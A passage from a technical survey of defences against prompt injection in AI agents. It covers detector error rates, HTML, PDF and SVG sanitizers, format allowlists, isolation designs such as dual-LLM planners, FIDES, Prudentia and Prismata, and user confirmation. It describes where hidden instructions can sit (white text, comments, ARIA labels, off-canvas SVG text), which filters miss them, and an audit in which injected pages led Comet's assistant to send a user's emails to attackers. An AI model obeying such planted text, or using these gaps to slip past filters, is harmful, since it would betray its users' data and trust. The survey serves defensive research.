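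Chen and colleagues tested detectors on screenshots of ordinary pages, although the detectors were looking for written injections. Four general models flagged between 6.7% and 33.8% of the harmless screenshots. The one closely related to the Qwen model that made no mistakes on the yoga pictures flagged 12.5%. The screenshot version of BrowseSafe-Guard did better, with an F1 of 93.3% and a false-positive rate of 6.1%.

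A detector can use less compute by measuring noise without a language model. Li and Li tried this with fixed thresholds from *SnapGuard*, a detector for agents that use screenshots. The thresholds flagged every WebInject picture, but also every harmless one. This is not a fair test of the complete system, because *SnapGuard* (2026) also describes using OCR to find text that urges the agent to act.

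On text, the kind of error MPIDetector made depended mostly on which model it used. With Gemini, it caught all 210 attacks but flagged 30 of 120 harmless passages. With Doubao, it flagged no harmless passages but missed 60 attacks.

### Most alarms on the open web would be false

Even a very low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. The share of alarms that are correct is:

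precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

In the part of Common Crawl that they searched, Khodayari and colleagues found about 8 injected pages per million. Suppose an operator scanned a million such pages with a detector that caught every injection and had PhantomLint's false-positive rate of 0.092%. It would raise 8 correct alarms and about 920 false ones:

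8 / (8 + 920) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, even with perfect recall. That share would be much lower for detectors with higher false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate taken from | Rate | False alarms per million pages | Correct alarms, if recall were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint, conference papers | 0.092% | 920 | 0.9% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML | 1.35% | 13,500 | 0.06% |
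| Claude Opus 5.5, HTML | 4.03% | 40,300 | 0.02% |
| GPT-6 Astra, HTML | 14.32% | 143,200 | 0.006% |

These figures combine rates from different collections. The rate of 8 per million comes from web pages, while PhantomLint's comes from scientific PDFs. Murray's test included only two web pages without a hidden prompt. PhantomLint could do worse on the web, where harmless hidden text is common, or better, because few web pages discuss reviews and job candidates. The harmless pages in BrowseSafe++ came from sites that had carried injections, so they may look more suspicious than the average page.

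The prevalence is also a lower bound. If the search found only one injected page in ten, the true figure would be 80 per million and the first row's precision would rise to 8%. Half the alarms would be correct only if about 920 pages per million were injected, over a hundred times the rate the search found.

Perplexity's records suggest that its deployed classifier raises many false alarms. The classifier flagged about 603,000 pages over roughly a year. Chen and colleagues added pages that matched suspicious phrases and removed duplicates, which left about 1.09 million candidates. Their panel of three models confirmed an injection in 58,036 of them, or 5.3%. Even if the classifier had flagged every confirmed page, only about a tenth of its alarms would have been correct.

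Long pages can raise the false alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues recommend splitting them into chunks and flagging the whole page if the detector flags any chunk. If each harmless chunk had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless page of ten chunks would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

A second check can remove many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending borderline cases to a slower reasoning model. If that model wrongly confirmed 4% of the 920 false alarms and missed no attacks, 37 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise from 0.9% to about 18%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because detectors tend to make mistakes on the same pages.

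How much precision an operator needs depends on what happens after an alarm. An agent that reads 200 harmless pages a day would raise a false alarm about once every five days at PhantomLint's false-alarm rate, which many users might accept, and about 29 times a day at GPT-6 Astra's. BrowseSafe's design replaces a flagged page with a short notice to the agent, so each false alarm would prevent the agent from reading a page it was supposed to read.

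False alarms are a much smaller problem for a conference than for a web browser. If one submission in a thousand contained a hidden prompt and PhantomLint caught them all, about half of its alarms would be correct. It flagged three of the 3,257 ICML papers, and someone could check those by opening each PDF and selecting the text.

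## Do cleaning files and limiting formats help?

When a detector raises a false alarm, the agent may lose a whole page. Sanitization can discard less, because it removes only the parts of a file where an instruction could hide, and the operator doesn't have to decide whether a sentence is an attack. An operator can also use a format allowlist to refuse complicated file types, or convert them to simpler ones. Both methods remove some places to hide instructions with almost no downside. But developers built most of today's sanitizers for another purpose, and some of the text an operator would want to delete is useful.

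### Sanitizers were built to remove code

Websites that display text from strangers have used sanitizers for years. If someone posts a forum comment containing a script, other visitors' browsers might run it and expose their login sessions. DOMPurify, an open-source library begun in 2014, prevents this by parsing the HTML or SVG and removing anything that could run as code. WICG's *HTML Sanitizer API*, a draft specification from a group that develops web proposals, would build a similar function into browsers, since a browser can detect fairly reliably when it is about to run code.

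An injected instruction isn't code. The white sentence in the paper supplier's price list is ordinary text with a style rule that sets its colour. DOMPurify would leave the sentence in place because it allows CSS, data attributes and ARIA attributes by default. It would be working correctly, since neither the words nor the colour can harm a browser.

SVG sanitizers have the same gap. Salesforce's *SVG Allowlist for Lightning Web Security* lists the SVG elements that the company considers safe on its platform. The list excludes scripts but includes the text, title and desc elements, and Salesforce warns developers that the platform does not sanitize input text. The supplier's SVG sign would therefore keep its title, its description and both prices, including last year's price below the bottom edge.

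Settings can matter as much as the choice of sanitizer. According to *Default sanitizer configuration* on MDN, a reference site for web developers, the browser's built-in sanitizer removes comments and data attributes by default. With a custom configuration, the browser automatically removes only items that could run scripts. A developer who customises the sanitizer to allow one more element may therefore have to exclude comments explicitly.

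### What each removal costs

An operator who wants to protect an agent needs a different list of things to remove, and most of them have some legitimate use.

| Carrier to remove | Useful content that may go with it | What remains for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | Little, once the software has read the file type | The whole page |
| Comments | Developers' explanations | All the page's text and labels |
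| Meta tags and JSON-LD | Summaries, prices and product details | The same claims in the page's text |
| Data attributes and hidden form fields | Values that scripts and forms need | Labels and text |
| Text hidden by CSS | Closed menus and text for screen readers | Visible and barely visible text |
| ARIA labels and alternative text | Names of icons and descriptions of pictures | Visible text |
| PDF layers and off-page text | Optional parts of a drawing | White, transparent and covered text |
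| SVG titles and descriptions | Explanations of charts | Text in the drawing, including text outside the canvas |
| Image metadata | Captions, dates, credits and locations | Text in the pixels |

HTTP headers are the easiest part to clean. Khodayari and colleagues found half of their injections in headers, and an agent that summarises pages doesn't need a header called X-LLM. Dropping unknown headers has no downside, but it only helps agents that read headers.

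Whether to remove comments depends on the agent's job. *When Skills Lie* (2026) looks at skills, files that explain to an agent which tools it has and how to use them. Skills use Markdown, a simple text format that can contain HTML comments. A reviewer who reads the formatted version doesn't see the comments, but the model often receives the raw file. In the paper's tests, malicious instructions in such a comment influenced models even though the user's request was harmless. Stripping comments from skills would remove these instructions without removing anything the reviewer had seen. But a coding agent needs the comments in the program it is editing.

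Developers also clean pages to save money, which can look like a security measure. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) describes a module that deletes scripts, style sheets, SVG drawings and elements hidden with the "display" or "visibility" rules, reducing tokens by up to 85%. It keeps data attributes because they help the agent find the same button after a site is redesigned. An instruction in a data attribute would therefore survive, and by this description white or off-screen text would too. Deleting every SVG also removes icon titles, which may be the only names some buttons have.

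PDF filters also miss some hidden text. Liu and Ming tested OpenDataLoader, a text extractor that advertises protection against prompt injection. Of their eleven kinds of hidden text, it removed tiny type, text of zero height and switched-off layers. It returned the other eight, including white, transparent and off-page text. OpenAI's service for GPT-5.5 also removed three kinds, but these included off-page text and not switched-off layers. An operator therefore can't assume that two products with a "hidden text filter" remove the same kinds of text.

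The service that runs the Kimi K2.6 model removed most standalone hidden paragraphs. When Liu and Ming instead added a few hidden characters to the end of a visible code, most of them got through, apparently because the filter checked whole blocks of text. Although a few characters are too short to form an instruction, they can change an account number.

In PDFs with altered fonts or replacement text, the visible words themselves produce false text when software extracts them, so a sanitizer has nothing hidden to delete. It would have to discard the font's ToUnicode table or the ActualText and read the words from the page image. That would remove the attacker's text, but also corrections that let legitimate documents be searched and read aloud.

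### A measurement on web pages

A sanitizer could reduce the attack success rate to zero by deleting every page, so the rate means little without a measure of what the system can still do. Guo and Wei (2026) report both in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*. They built a system that searches a collection of 6,200 pages resembling social media posts and gives the best passages to a model, which answers the user's question. Attackers had planted instructions in some of the pages. The prompt already told the model not to follow instructions in the passages.

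The study compared two kinds of cleaning. DOMPurify removed hidden elements and risky attributes, while Unicode normalization removed zero-width characters and replaced lookalike characters with ordinary ones. The "All defences" condition added a rule that the model must support every sentence of its answer with a citation.

| Carrier | No defence | Sanitization | Normalization | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
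| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alternative text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Sanitization cut the attack success rate by roughly 60% to 67% for hidden elements, off-screen text and alternative text, but had almost no effect on ARIA labels or zero-width characters. The ARIA result is consistent with the researchers leaving DOMPurify's ARIA setting at its default, which lets these labels through. But the default also lets style rules and alternative text through, so they must have changed other settings or added their own rules. Installing DOMPurify with its default settings would probably not reproduce these gains.

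Guo and Wei found that 49% of the attacks that still succeeded after the defences involved commands in the visible body text. The sanitizer was supposed to keep visible text, and about half the pages in the collection were variants with visible text. Requiring citations helped most with attacks of this kind.

Sanitization and normalization together reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points, and sanitization added only 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about a second. On 2,350 real blogs, documentation pages and forum threads, sanitization lowered the attack success rate from 22.7% to 12.0%. When the instructions were adapted to the defences, sanitization lowered the rate from 28.9% to 15.8%.

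These tests used four open models, the newest from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The relative differences between carriers are more informative because they depend mainly on which text the sanitizer removes. The small loss of answers is also specific to the task. A question whose answer was only in a picture's alternative text or a closed menu would be much harder to answer after cleaning. The collection included about 200 pages of PDF text and SVG titles and descriptions, but the paper gives no separate results for them, so how much cleaning helps with injected SVG text is still unmeasured.

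### Why not delete everything hidden?

A simple rule would be to delete whatever a person can't see. This works well on some pages. For example, many sites begin with a skip link, which lets keyboard users jump past the menu and stays off the screen until they select it. An agent doesn't need that link to summarise the page.

Other hidden text helps readers understand the page. Suppose the paper supplier's page shows the old price crossed out, followed by the new one, with hidden labels reading "old price" and "new price" for blind customers. If a sanitizer deletes the labels and then converts the page to plain text, the crossing-out disappears too, and the agent receives "5 euros 4 euros" with no way to tell which price applies.

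Closed menus and panels are harder to clean, because people can open them and read the text inside. The supplier might put its returns policy in a closed panel. If the sanitizer deletes the panel, the agent may report that the supplier doesn't accept returns. The operator could keep any text that a button can reveal, but an attacker could then hide instructions behind a button. It is safer for the agent to open the panel and read the text on the screen. This takes extra steps, but the person watching can see the same text.

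A sanitizer that works on the downloaded HTML misses any text that scripts add later, and a page can hide or reveal text after the check. DOMPurify's documentation warns that changing HTML after sanitizing it can easily undo the protection. An operator should therefore clean the version that the agent is about to read, and clean it again when the page changes.

In a scanned PDF, the page is a picture and the searchable words are in a layer of invisible text. A sanitizer that deletes invisible text would therefore leave a text-only agent with an empty document. Keeping the whole layer isn't safe either, because an attacker could add a sentence that doesn't appear in the scan. The operator has to compare the layer with the picture, or discard the layer and run OCR again.

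How much harmless text the rule would remove depends on the file type. In the real files that Li examined, 7% of Word documents contained hidden text and 6% of spreadsheets had a hidden sheet, while most presentations had speaker notes. Someone who asks for a summary of a presentation may well want the notes included. The rule would seem to remove less from PDFs, since Liu and Ming's scanner flagged signs of hidden text in only 0.48% of 5,000 PDFs from the web and 0.11% of 4,722 academic papers. The web figure seems low for a collection that probably includes some searchable scans, so it may exclude their invisible text layers.

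### Visibility depends on the finished page

An operator who wants to delete hidden text has to find it first, and HTML tags alone don't reveal which text is hidden. A white sentence on a white background can be in an ordinary paragraph. The rule that makes the sentence white may be in a separate file, and the background may come from another rule that applies to the whole page. Whether a picture covers the sentence can depend on the size of the browser window.

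A sanitizer can catch most off-screen and tiny text by checking the final colour, size and position that a browser computes for each element. It can still miss text that blends into a background photograph or uses a font whose letters are all blank. Murray's method of running OCR on the rendered page handles these cases.

Office files are more predictable. Li points out that the file format mostly determines what is visible, so software can apply the display rules without drawing the page. The software still has to consider the rules together. For example, Li's program deletes white text only if the page is also white, so that it keeps white headings on coloured pages.

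The check has to come before flattening, as it does in *ResumeShield* (2026), a design for protecting automated résumé screening. The program keeps only what a browser would display, then cleans up unusual characters, replaces text that matches known instruction patterns with a marker, and puts the rest inside a labelled block that the model should treat as data. The marker lets someone review later what the software removed. The program also strips any imitation of the block's boundaries from the résumé so that an applicant can't end the block early.

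Flattening a page to plain text sanitizes it only partly. It usually removes comments, data attributes and ARIA labels, but it keeps white and off-screen text, and later programs can't tell that this text was hidden. The models that Khodayari and colleagues tested followed more injections in plain text than in any other view of the page.

An operator who needs the hidden text could keep it and label it as not visible on the page. This would preserve speaker notes and the contents of closed panels while giving the model a reason to distrust commands in them. None of the studies described here tested how well models use such labels.

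### Refusing and converting formats

A format allowlist depends on the software identifying each file's format correctly. File names are easy to change, so *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security design, also compares the declared type with the file's first few bytes, which in many formats are always the same. A PNG file, for example, starts with a fixed signature that a web page renamed "photo.png" lacks. SVG and HTML are text formats without a comparable signature, so software has to parse part of the file to recognise them.

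File type validation prevents one type of file from being passed off as another. It doesn't detect injected instructions, because a PDF with white text on a white background is still a valid PDF.

Some files are valid in two formats. For example, one file can be both an image and a ZIP archive, because an image decoder reads from the beginning and stops when the picture is complete, while a program that opens ZIP archives looks for the list of contents near the end. An allowlist that permits images would admit the file, and a coding agent that tried to unpack it could find documents inside.

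*On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) describes ImSan, a small tool that opens an image and writes the picture to a new file without any metadata. This removes anything stored before or after the picture or in its comment fields. Re-encoding of this kind would also have removed the antivirus test string that researchers once added to the end of a JPEG.

Stripping metadata also removes captions, credits, dates and locations, which a photo archive or a criminal investigator may need. The software has to apply the camera's orientation setting before discarding it, or some photos will end up sideways. Stripping metadata protects the model only when another program would have passed the caption on as text, and it doesn't remove words in the picture itself.

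SVG shows most clearly what conversion can achieve. The table assumes that the operator also removes SVG code from inside web pages and documents.

| Text in an SVG file | Operator refuses SVG | Operator converts SVG to PNG | Operator only removes scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and description | Gone | Gone | Usually kept |
| Comments and metadata | Gone | Gone | Depends on the sanitizer |
| Text outside the canvas | Gone | Gone | Kept |
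| Visible text | Gone | Kept as pixels | Kept |
| Text too faint for people | Gone | Kept as pixels | Kept |

Converting SVGs to pixel images is the better choice for an agent that only needs to look at logos and charts. Conversion removes links, exact coordinates and descriptions for blind readers, and it may make small labels hard to read. A coding agent that has to change an icon's colour needs the SVG source, so the operator can't refuse or convert the file for that task.

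The assumption about code inside other files is hard to meet. Developers often paste SVG directly into HTML. A Word document is a ZIP archive of XML files and pictures, and a PDF can carry attachments. An operator who blocks files ending in ".svg" but accepts these formats may still let SVG in. The operator has to unpack each container and apply the allowlist to everything inside it.

Refusing SVG also does little to stop an attacker who can switch formats. They can hide instructions in HTML comments, labels and text hidden by CSS, or in a PDF's white text, layers and replacement text. They can also use a PNG's metadata or the picture itself, or zero-width characters in a plain-text file. The main reason to refuse SVG is that it can contain dangerous scripts, since there is little evidence of injections through SVG. There appears to be no published test of how much a format allowlist reduces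 attacks on agents.

### Rebuilding the document

Content disarm and reconstruction, or CDR, takes re-encoding further. The software breaks down an incoming file and builds a new one using only approved kinds of content. Companies sell CDR products for email and file uploads, mainly to remove macros and other malicious code without having to recognise it.

A CDR product that rebuilds a Word document has to keep the text, because the recipient wants it. A sentence hidden in white text would probably survive unless the product also checks visibility or turns the pages into pictures. No public test seems to have measured commercial CDR products against injected instructions written as ordinary text. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* left these products out even though it covers malware, the problem they were designed for.

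Li's program Prism comes closest to such a test. It reconstructs the text a person would see in an Office file. For Word and Excel, it uses the format's rules to work out which text is visible and how each number appears. Where the position of a text box affects the meaning, Prism renders the document with two programs and has a vision model read both images. If the readings differ, it reports the passage as ambiguous. In one of Li's examples, a floating box containing the word "not" can reverse the meaning of "the contract is valid", depending on where the program displaying the document places the box.

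Li generated 28 files with misleading content and tested three models on each. The models got all 84 answers wrong when given text from an ordinary extractor, but were never misled when given text from Prism. Prism also recovered headers, footers and footnotes that several common extractors drop. Footers appear in 56% of the Word documents in Li's sample, and one test file had a pump's pressure limit in its footer.

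| Part of Prism | Average time per document | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Format rules | 0.5 milliseconds | Most Word and Excel content |
| Drawing the document and reading the pictures | 12 seconds | Text boxes and nearly all presentations |

Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents when used as a warning system alongside an existing extractor. Several of these did contain text that a reader wouldn't see.

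The test files contained false claims and misleading formats, but no injected commands. Prism should also remove a hidden command, since it would be in the same parts of the file, but Li did not test this. The same person designed the files and the defence, which usually makes a defence look better than it is. In a separate test, text half a point high got past the format rules. The slower check uses a picture of the file, and Li has not yet tested it on text this small. A version that used the text stored in a PDF copy would have missed it too.

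### Removing the instruction itself

Prism reproduces what a person sees, so it would keep a visible instruction, as would any other method that filters by visibility. To remove a visible instruction from a product review or a forum comment, a sanitizer has to classify the text by its meaning, which is as difficult as detection. A mistake, however, deletes a sentence or a section instead of blocking the whole page.

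*SPILLWAY* (2026) cleans content with fixed rules, which makes it fast and predictable. Its sanitizer removes forged labels that make text look like a message from the user or the system, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's bank account has changed. The last rule targets a common fraud, but it would also remove honest notices from companies that have changed banks.

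Where the deletion stops also matters. When *SPILLWAY* finds a clause that addresses the agent, it removes everything from there to the end of the tool's output. This deals with long injections, but a single sentence near the top of a page could make the agent lose most of the content. A competitor could keep an agent from reading a supplier's reviews by writing the first review and addressing the agent in it.

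Other sanitizers use a language model. *VIGIL* (2026) prompts a model to reduce a tool's description to objective facts. The model deletes commands, recommendations, prohibitions, and claims such as a file being locked or a certain method being the only one available, but keeps the formal documentation of the tool's inputs and outputs. This is reasonable for a tool whose function fits in one sentence, though it would also delete a genuine warning never to run the tool on live data. The same rules would delete almost all of a recipe or an installation guide.

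*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) tries to avoid this by checking whether text supports the user's task. Its example is a spam filter, which must read an email without obeying an instruction in it to forward everything. The method doesn't rely on formatting to locate the injection, so it could work on visible text and on pages that have already been flattened. It should work best when the injection is unrelated to the user's request.

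By default, *PISanitizer* (2025) prompts a model to follow any instructions in the document. It does this in a separate step before the real task, so that when the model responds to an injected instruction, the software can find and remove the text responsible. However, if the user has uploaded an exam or a to-do list, the document contains many legitimate instructions, which this method could also remove.

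The scam page with fake Python documentation would be hard for all of these methods to handle, because its demand to buy a licence looked like a step in genuine documentation. A sanitizer that removes instructions would remove the scam but also the directions the agent was looking for. One that keeps whatever supports the user's task might keep the payment link.

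## Does isolating the renderer or the untrusted content help?

No sanitizer can reliably remove an instruction that looks like a normal part of a page, so developers also try to limit what such an instruction can do. They call several measures "isolation", but these protect against different things. Sandboxed rendering keeps a file's code away from the user's computer but does not stop hidden instructions. Render-only input keeps unrendered text away from the model. Information-flow control lets an agent use untrusted content but stops that content from determining the agent's actions.

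### A sandbox stops code, not sentences

Suppose the firm's agent opens the paper supplier's price list in a browser on a disposable virtual machine. A script on the page that exploited a browser flaw could damage only that machine. The virtual machine would also limit the harm from a flaw like the one in ExifTool, which let a crafted image run commands.

The supplier's sentence in white text passes through the sandbox, because the sandbox has to return the page's contents to be useful. The model then reads the sentence outside the sandbox, where it has access to the firm's email and order forms.

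Browsers also enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents a script from one site from reading another site's pages. A malicious page in one tab therefore can't read the email in the next, but an agent that works across tabs may be able to. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) compared seven browsers with built-in agents and found that the rules about what the agent may read varied widely. In the least restrictive browsers, a page with a successful injection could use the agent to steal content from other sites or forge the user's actions there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner built a complete attack on ChatGPT Atlas and found that several other browsers met the preconditions for one. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) also attributes leaks between sites in several of these browsers to inadequate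 isolation.

Trail of Bits, hired by Perplexity, tested the company's Comet browser in April 2025, before its launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, describes test pages that posed as summarization guidance, a security check, a system message or a request from the user. In every exploit, the user only asked Comet's assistant to summarize a page. The assistant then opened Gmail, where the user was signed in, and sent the user's emails to the attackers' server.

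In these attacks, the assistant used abilities Perplexity had given it and no code escaped from the browser, so a better sandbox around the page would not have stopped them. The post gives no success rates, and one fake warning stopped working after the auditors made trivial changes to its spelling. Perplexity's security lead said the company closed the gaps before launch.

To address the underlying problem, the auditors recommend treating outside content as less trusted than the user's request and giving the agent only the permissions it needs. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies the second recommendation by sandboxing the agent instead of the page, which limits what the agent can do in the browser regardless of what it has read. Google's design for Chrome takes a similar approach. According to *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić,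 Zverev and colleagues, 2026), a model that never sees web content checks each action, and the browser lets the agent access only sites related to the task.

Such limits could have kept Comet's assistant out of Gmail while it summarized an unrelated page. They would do little against hidden instructions in the price list, because the supplier's site is related to the task and the buyer asked for a draft order.

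### What a picture of the page leaves out

With render-only input, the model receives a picture that leaves out everything the browser didn't draw, including headers, comments, structured data, ARIA labels, a PDF's replacement text and a photo's embedded caption. The operator therefore doesn't have to find hidden text or judge anyone's intentions.

None of the studies described here measured this defence by itself. The closest evidence comes from Liu and Ming, who found that Gemini 3's web chat repeated none of their planted text from short PDFs, probably because it rendered them. The defence doesn't stop visible instructions. It also lets through text that is too faint for people to see or that appears only after resizing, as the screenshot attack on Comet and the Gemini attacks showed.

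The agent also loses information it needs, some of it important for security. A picture of the price list may show the word "Order" in blue, but not the address behind it, so the agent can't tell whether the link leads to the supplier or to a stranger's site. On a form, the agent can't see the options in a closed drop-down list or read the label of an unfamiliar icon. It also has to choose a point on the screen to click, and a small error can make it click the neighbouring button.

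Input size matters less on web pages than in long documents, since a screenshot added little to the agent's input in Enomoto and colleagues' tests. An operator could also keep the page's structure for ordinary software to use without showing it to the model, so the supplier's hidden sentence would still never reach the model. When the model chose a point on the screen, the software would look up the element there, read the link's address and check it against a list of permitted sites.

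Many agents receive both a screenshot and the accessibility tree, so their input isn't render-only. The tree still contains the hidden label, and the model can still obey it. In the Android tests, attacks using hidden metadata succeeded just as often with screenshots as without. Screenshots protect the agent only if the operator withholds the tree, or uses software to compare the tree with the screenshot and delete anything the screenshot doesn't show.

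### Buying paper without reading the price list

An agent can also complete a task without letting the model that plans its actions read the untrusted pages. For the firm's paper order, it could work like this:

1. The planner, a model that can call tools, reads the buyer's request, which names the three suppliers and gives their order addresses.
2. The planner asks for the three price lists. Software stores each one in a variable and labels it untrusted. The planner sees the variables' names but not their contents.
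3. The planner has a second model read each variable and return the price of a ream. This quarantined model reads the white sentence, but it has no tools, and the software rejects any answer that isn't a number.
4. Ordinary code picks the lowest of the three numbers.
5. The planner drafts an order to the matching supplier, using the address from the buyer's request.

Willison proposed the basic arrangement, the dual LLM pattern, in 2023. A hidden instruction never reaches the model that chooses the steps, so it can't add a step to the plan, such as emailing a firm's accounts to a stranger.

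A hidden instruction can still make the quarantined model return a false price. If the supplier's page gets that model to answer "0.01", the code will pick that supplier, and the firm will get a draft order to the wrong company even though nobody hijacked the plan. Isolation helps greatly against most attacks, but only a little against the price-list attack, in which the supplier only wants to win the comparison. To stop that attack, the operator also needs to check for implausible prices.

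The labels matter when the agent combines data or acts on it. Any result computed from x and y gets the join of their labels, which is the least permissive combination:

label(result) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

When labels track trust, the join of "trusted" and "untrusted" is "untrusted". When they track secrecy, each label can be the set of people who may read the data, and the join is the set of people who appear in both labels. If the buyer and the manager may read the budget, and the buyer and the supplier may read a private quote, only the buyer may read a document that draws on both.

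Before each tool call, software compares the labels with fixed rules. It permits an action with consequences, such as placing an order, only if no untrusted content influenced the decision. It permits the agent to send data if no untrusted content influenced that decision or if every recipient is already allowed to read the data. These checks are ordinary code, so the wording of a file cannot override them, but they work only if someone has labelled the sources correctly.

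Some tasks can't be planned without reading the untrusted content. If the buyer asks the agent to follow the ordering instructions in a supplier's email, the planner has to open the variable and read the email. From then on, the software treats everything the planner decides as untrusted, and blocks its consequential actions or asks the user to approve them.

### An agent that knows the rules

Earlier systems of this kind completed up to 30% fewer tasks than unprotected agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this comparison is unfair because it scores the protected agent on what it can do without human help, while the unprotected agent would, in real use, stop for approval before doing anything important. They propose counting the approvals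 as well.

The agent Prudentia extends FIDES, an earlier system whose planner isn't given the rules the software will enforce. Prudentia's planner is given the rules and the current labels, and must justify opening a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of content instead of approving each action that follows. For an email listing ten tasks, the user would endorse the email once, whereas a planner that read it without endorsement would need ten approvals.

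The table shows the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini as the planner.

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Adds labels and rules | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

With at least one model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed fewer approvals than FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

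Kolluri and colleagues did not measure attacks on AgentDojo. They state that the design prevents any attack from succeeding, assuming that a person would refuse any harmful action the agent proposed. They did run attacks on WASP, the benchmark of hand-written injections that Syros and colleagues used for comparison. The 84 cases they ran put instructions in forum posts and in issues on a code-hosting site. They counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent from the user's task, even if the agent never reached the attacker's goal.

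| Site | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, Prudentia | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 14.6% to 29.2% | 0% | 62.5% to 72.9% | 72.9% to 85.4% |
| Forum | 36.1% to 61.1% | 0% | 25.0% to 47.2% | 50.0% to 63.9% |

The ranges cover four OpenAI models, all now old. With every model, Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent, because the injections did not divert it. It also needed no approvals.

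WASP is close to the best case for the design because every user task was to upvote a post or comment on it, which an agent can do without reading what strangers wrote. An agent that has to compare reviews or follow a repair guide can't avoid untrusted text so easily. In Choi and colleagues' tests, strict data tracking more than halved the share of harmless tasks completed.

### A click has no meaning by itself

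Rules about tool calls work well when the call describes what it does. A call to send an email, for example, includes the recipient and the text. But a web agent's calls look more like "click element 101", which might place an order, publish a comment or reset a password. Finding out which requires reading the page, and the page may contain the attacker's text.

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to work out what each button does while reading as little of the page as possible. Suppose a rival posts a customer review on the paper supplier's site that tells agents to change the email address on the buyer's account. Prismata takes three steps before the agent sees the page.

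For each button, link and form field, a model reads the user's task and the chain of elements from the top of the DOM down to that control, then decides whether the task requires the control. The chain for the account settings button doesn't include the reviews, so the rival's text can't influence the decision. The model decides that buying paper doesn't require the button, so Prismata disables it.

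A model also works down the page from the top, labeling the source of each element before it processes its contents. For example, it marks everything in a container called "Customer reviews" as user content without reading the reviews. An element can never be trusted more than the one that contains it. If the task needs the reviews, the agent may read them but not click anything in them.

Another model receives only the user's task and selects the content sources the agent needs. Ordinary code then removes the rest and later rejects any click that the labels don't allow.

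The design relies on strangers' text rarely being in the chain that leads to a control. Villa and colleagues checked this on 5,664 real pages, using language models to identify the untrusted content. Of the 90,408 pieces they found, 1,086 contained a control. In all but 94 of these, something earlier in the chain, such as a heading, gave a warning. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, which shouldn't change anything on a properly built site. Excluding those links left 15 cases, or 0.017% of all the untrusted pieces.

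They then tested three kinds of malicious pop-up against a GPT-5.4-mini agent on WebArena, a set of realistic website copies. They counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content, for example by clicking its link.

| Condition | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with it | Tasks completed without Prismata | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
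| No attack | Not applicable | Not applicable | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Fake shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| Fake "task completed" message | 92.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |

On average, the defence cut attack success from 85.5% to 0.7% and raised task completion under attack from 4.5% to 23.0%. Without an attack, it lowered task completion by 3.3 percentage points, or about a ninth of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. In a smaller test with attacks adapted to the defence, it cut attack success from 65–100% to zero.

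Only one of the 21 WASP attacks worked without Prismata, so the WASP results are almost no evidence of whether it helps. Over 20 tasks, Prismata made the average time spent on model requests about two and a half times as long, although caching limited the increase in cost to 47%. Prismata covers only text, so it would not stop an instruction in a product photo.

Nikolić and colleagues replace each untrusted part of the page with a labelled box, such as "user comment", before the browser draws the page, so the agent can work from a screenshot that contains no untrusted text or images. To get information about what a box replaced, the agent queries a quarantined model whose output is limited to a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list.

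With the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks on ten purpose-built websites as they did without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Strengthened versions of the WASP attacks never succeeded. In the main tests, the researchers marked every untrusted element themselves, assuming that site owners would do the same. Marking three large real sites took 15 to 30 style selectors per site.

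Prismata and the masking system both assume that the site's owner is honest and that the danger comes from reviews, comments and advertisements. This is an important weakness against hidden instructions, because the owner may have written them. The paper supplier owns the price list, so both systems could treat the white sentence as trusted content and show it to the agent. Site operators also wrote most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, and the attackers behind the fake Python documentation controlled the whole page.

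Nikolić and colleagues suggest using their method for sites on a trusted list and weaker defences elsewhere. This makes sense for a bank or a large shop. For a supplier the firm has never dealt with, the operator would have to treat the whole page as untrusted, as in the example with variables.

### Asking the user

When it's unclear from the rules whether an action is safe, the agent can ask the user to confirm it. Most commercial agents already do this for some sensitive actions, such as running code or deleting files. Confirmation is a good last defence against a hidden instruction to send money, because the user will probably notice a payment to a stranger.

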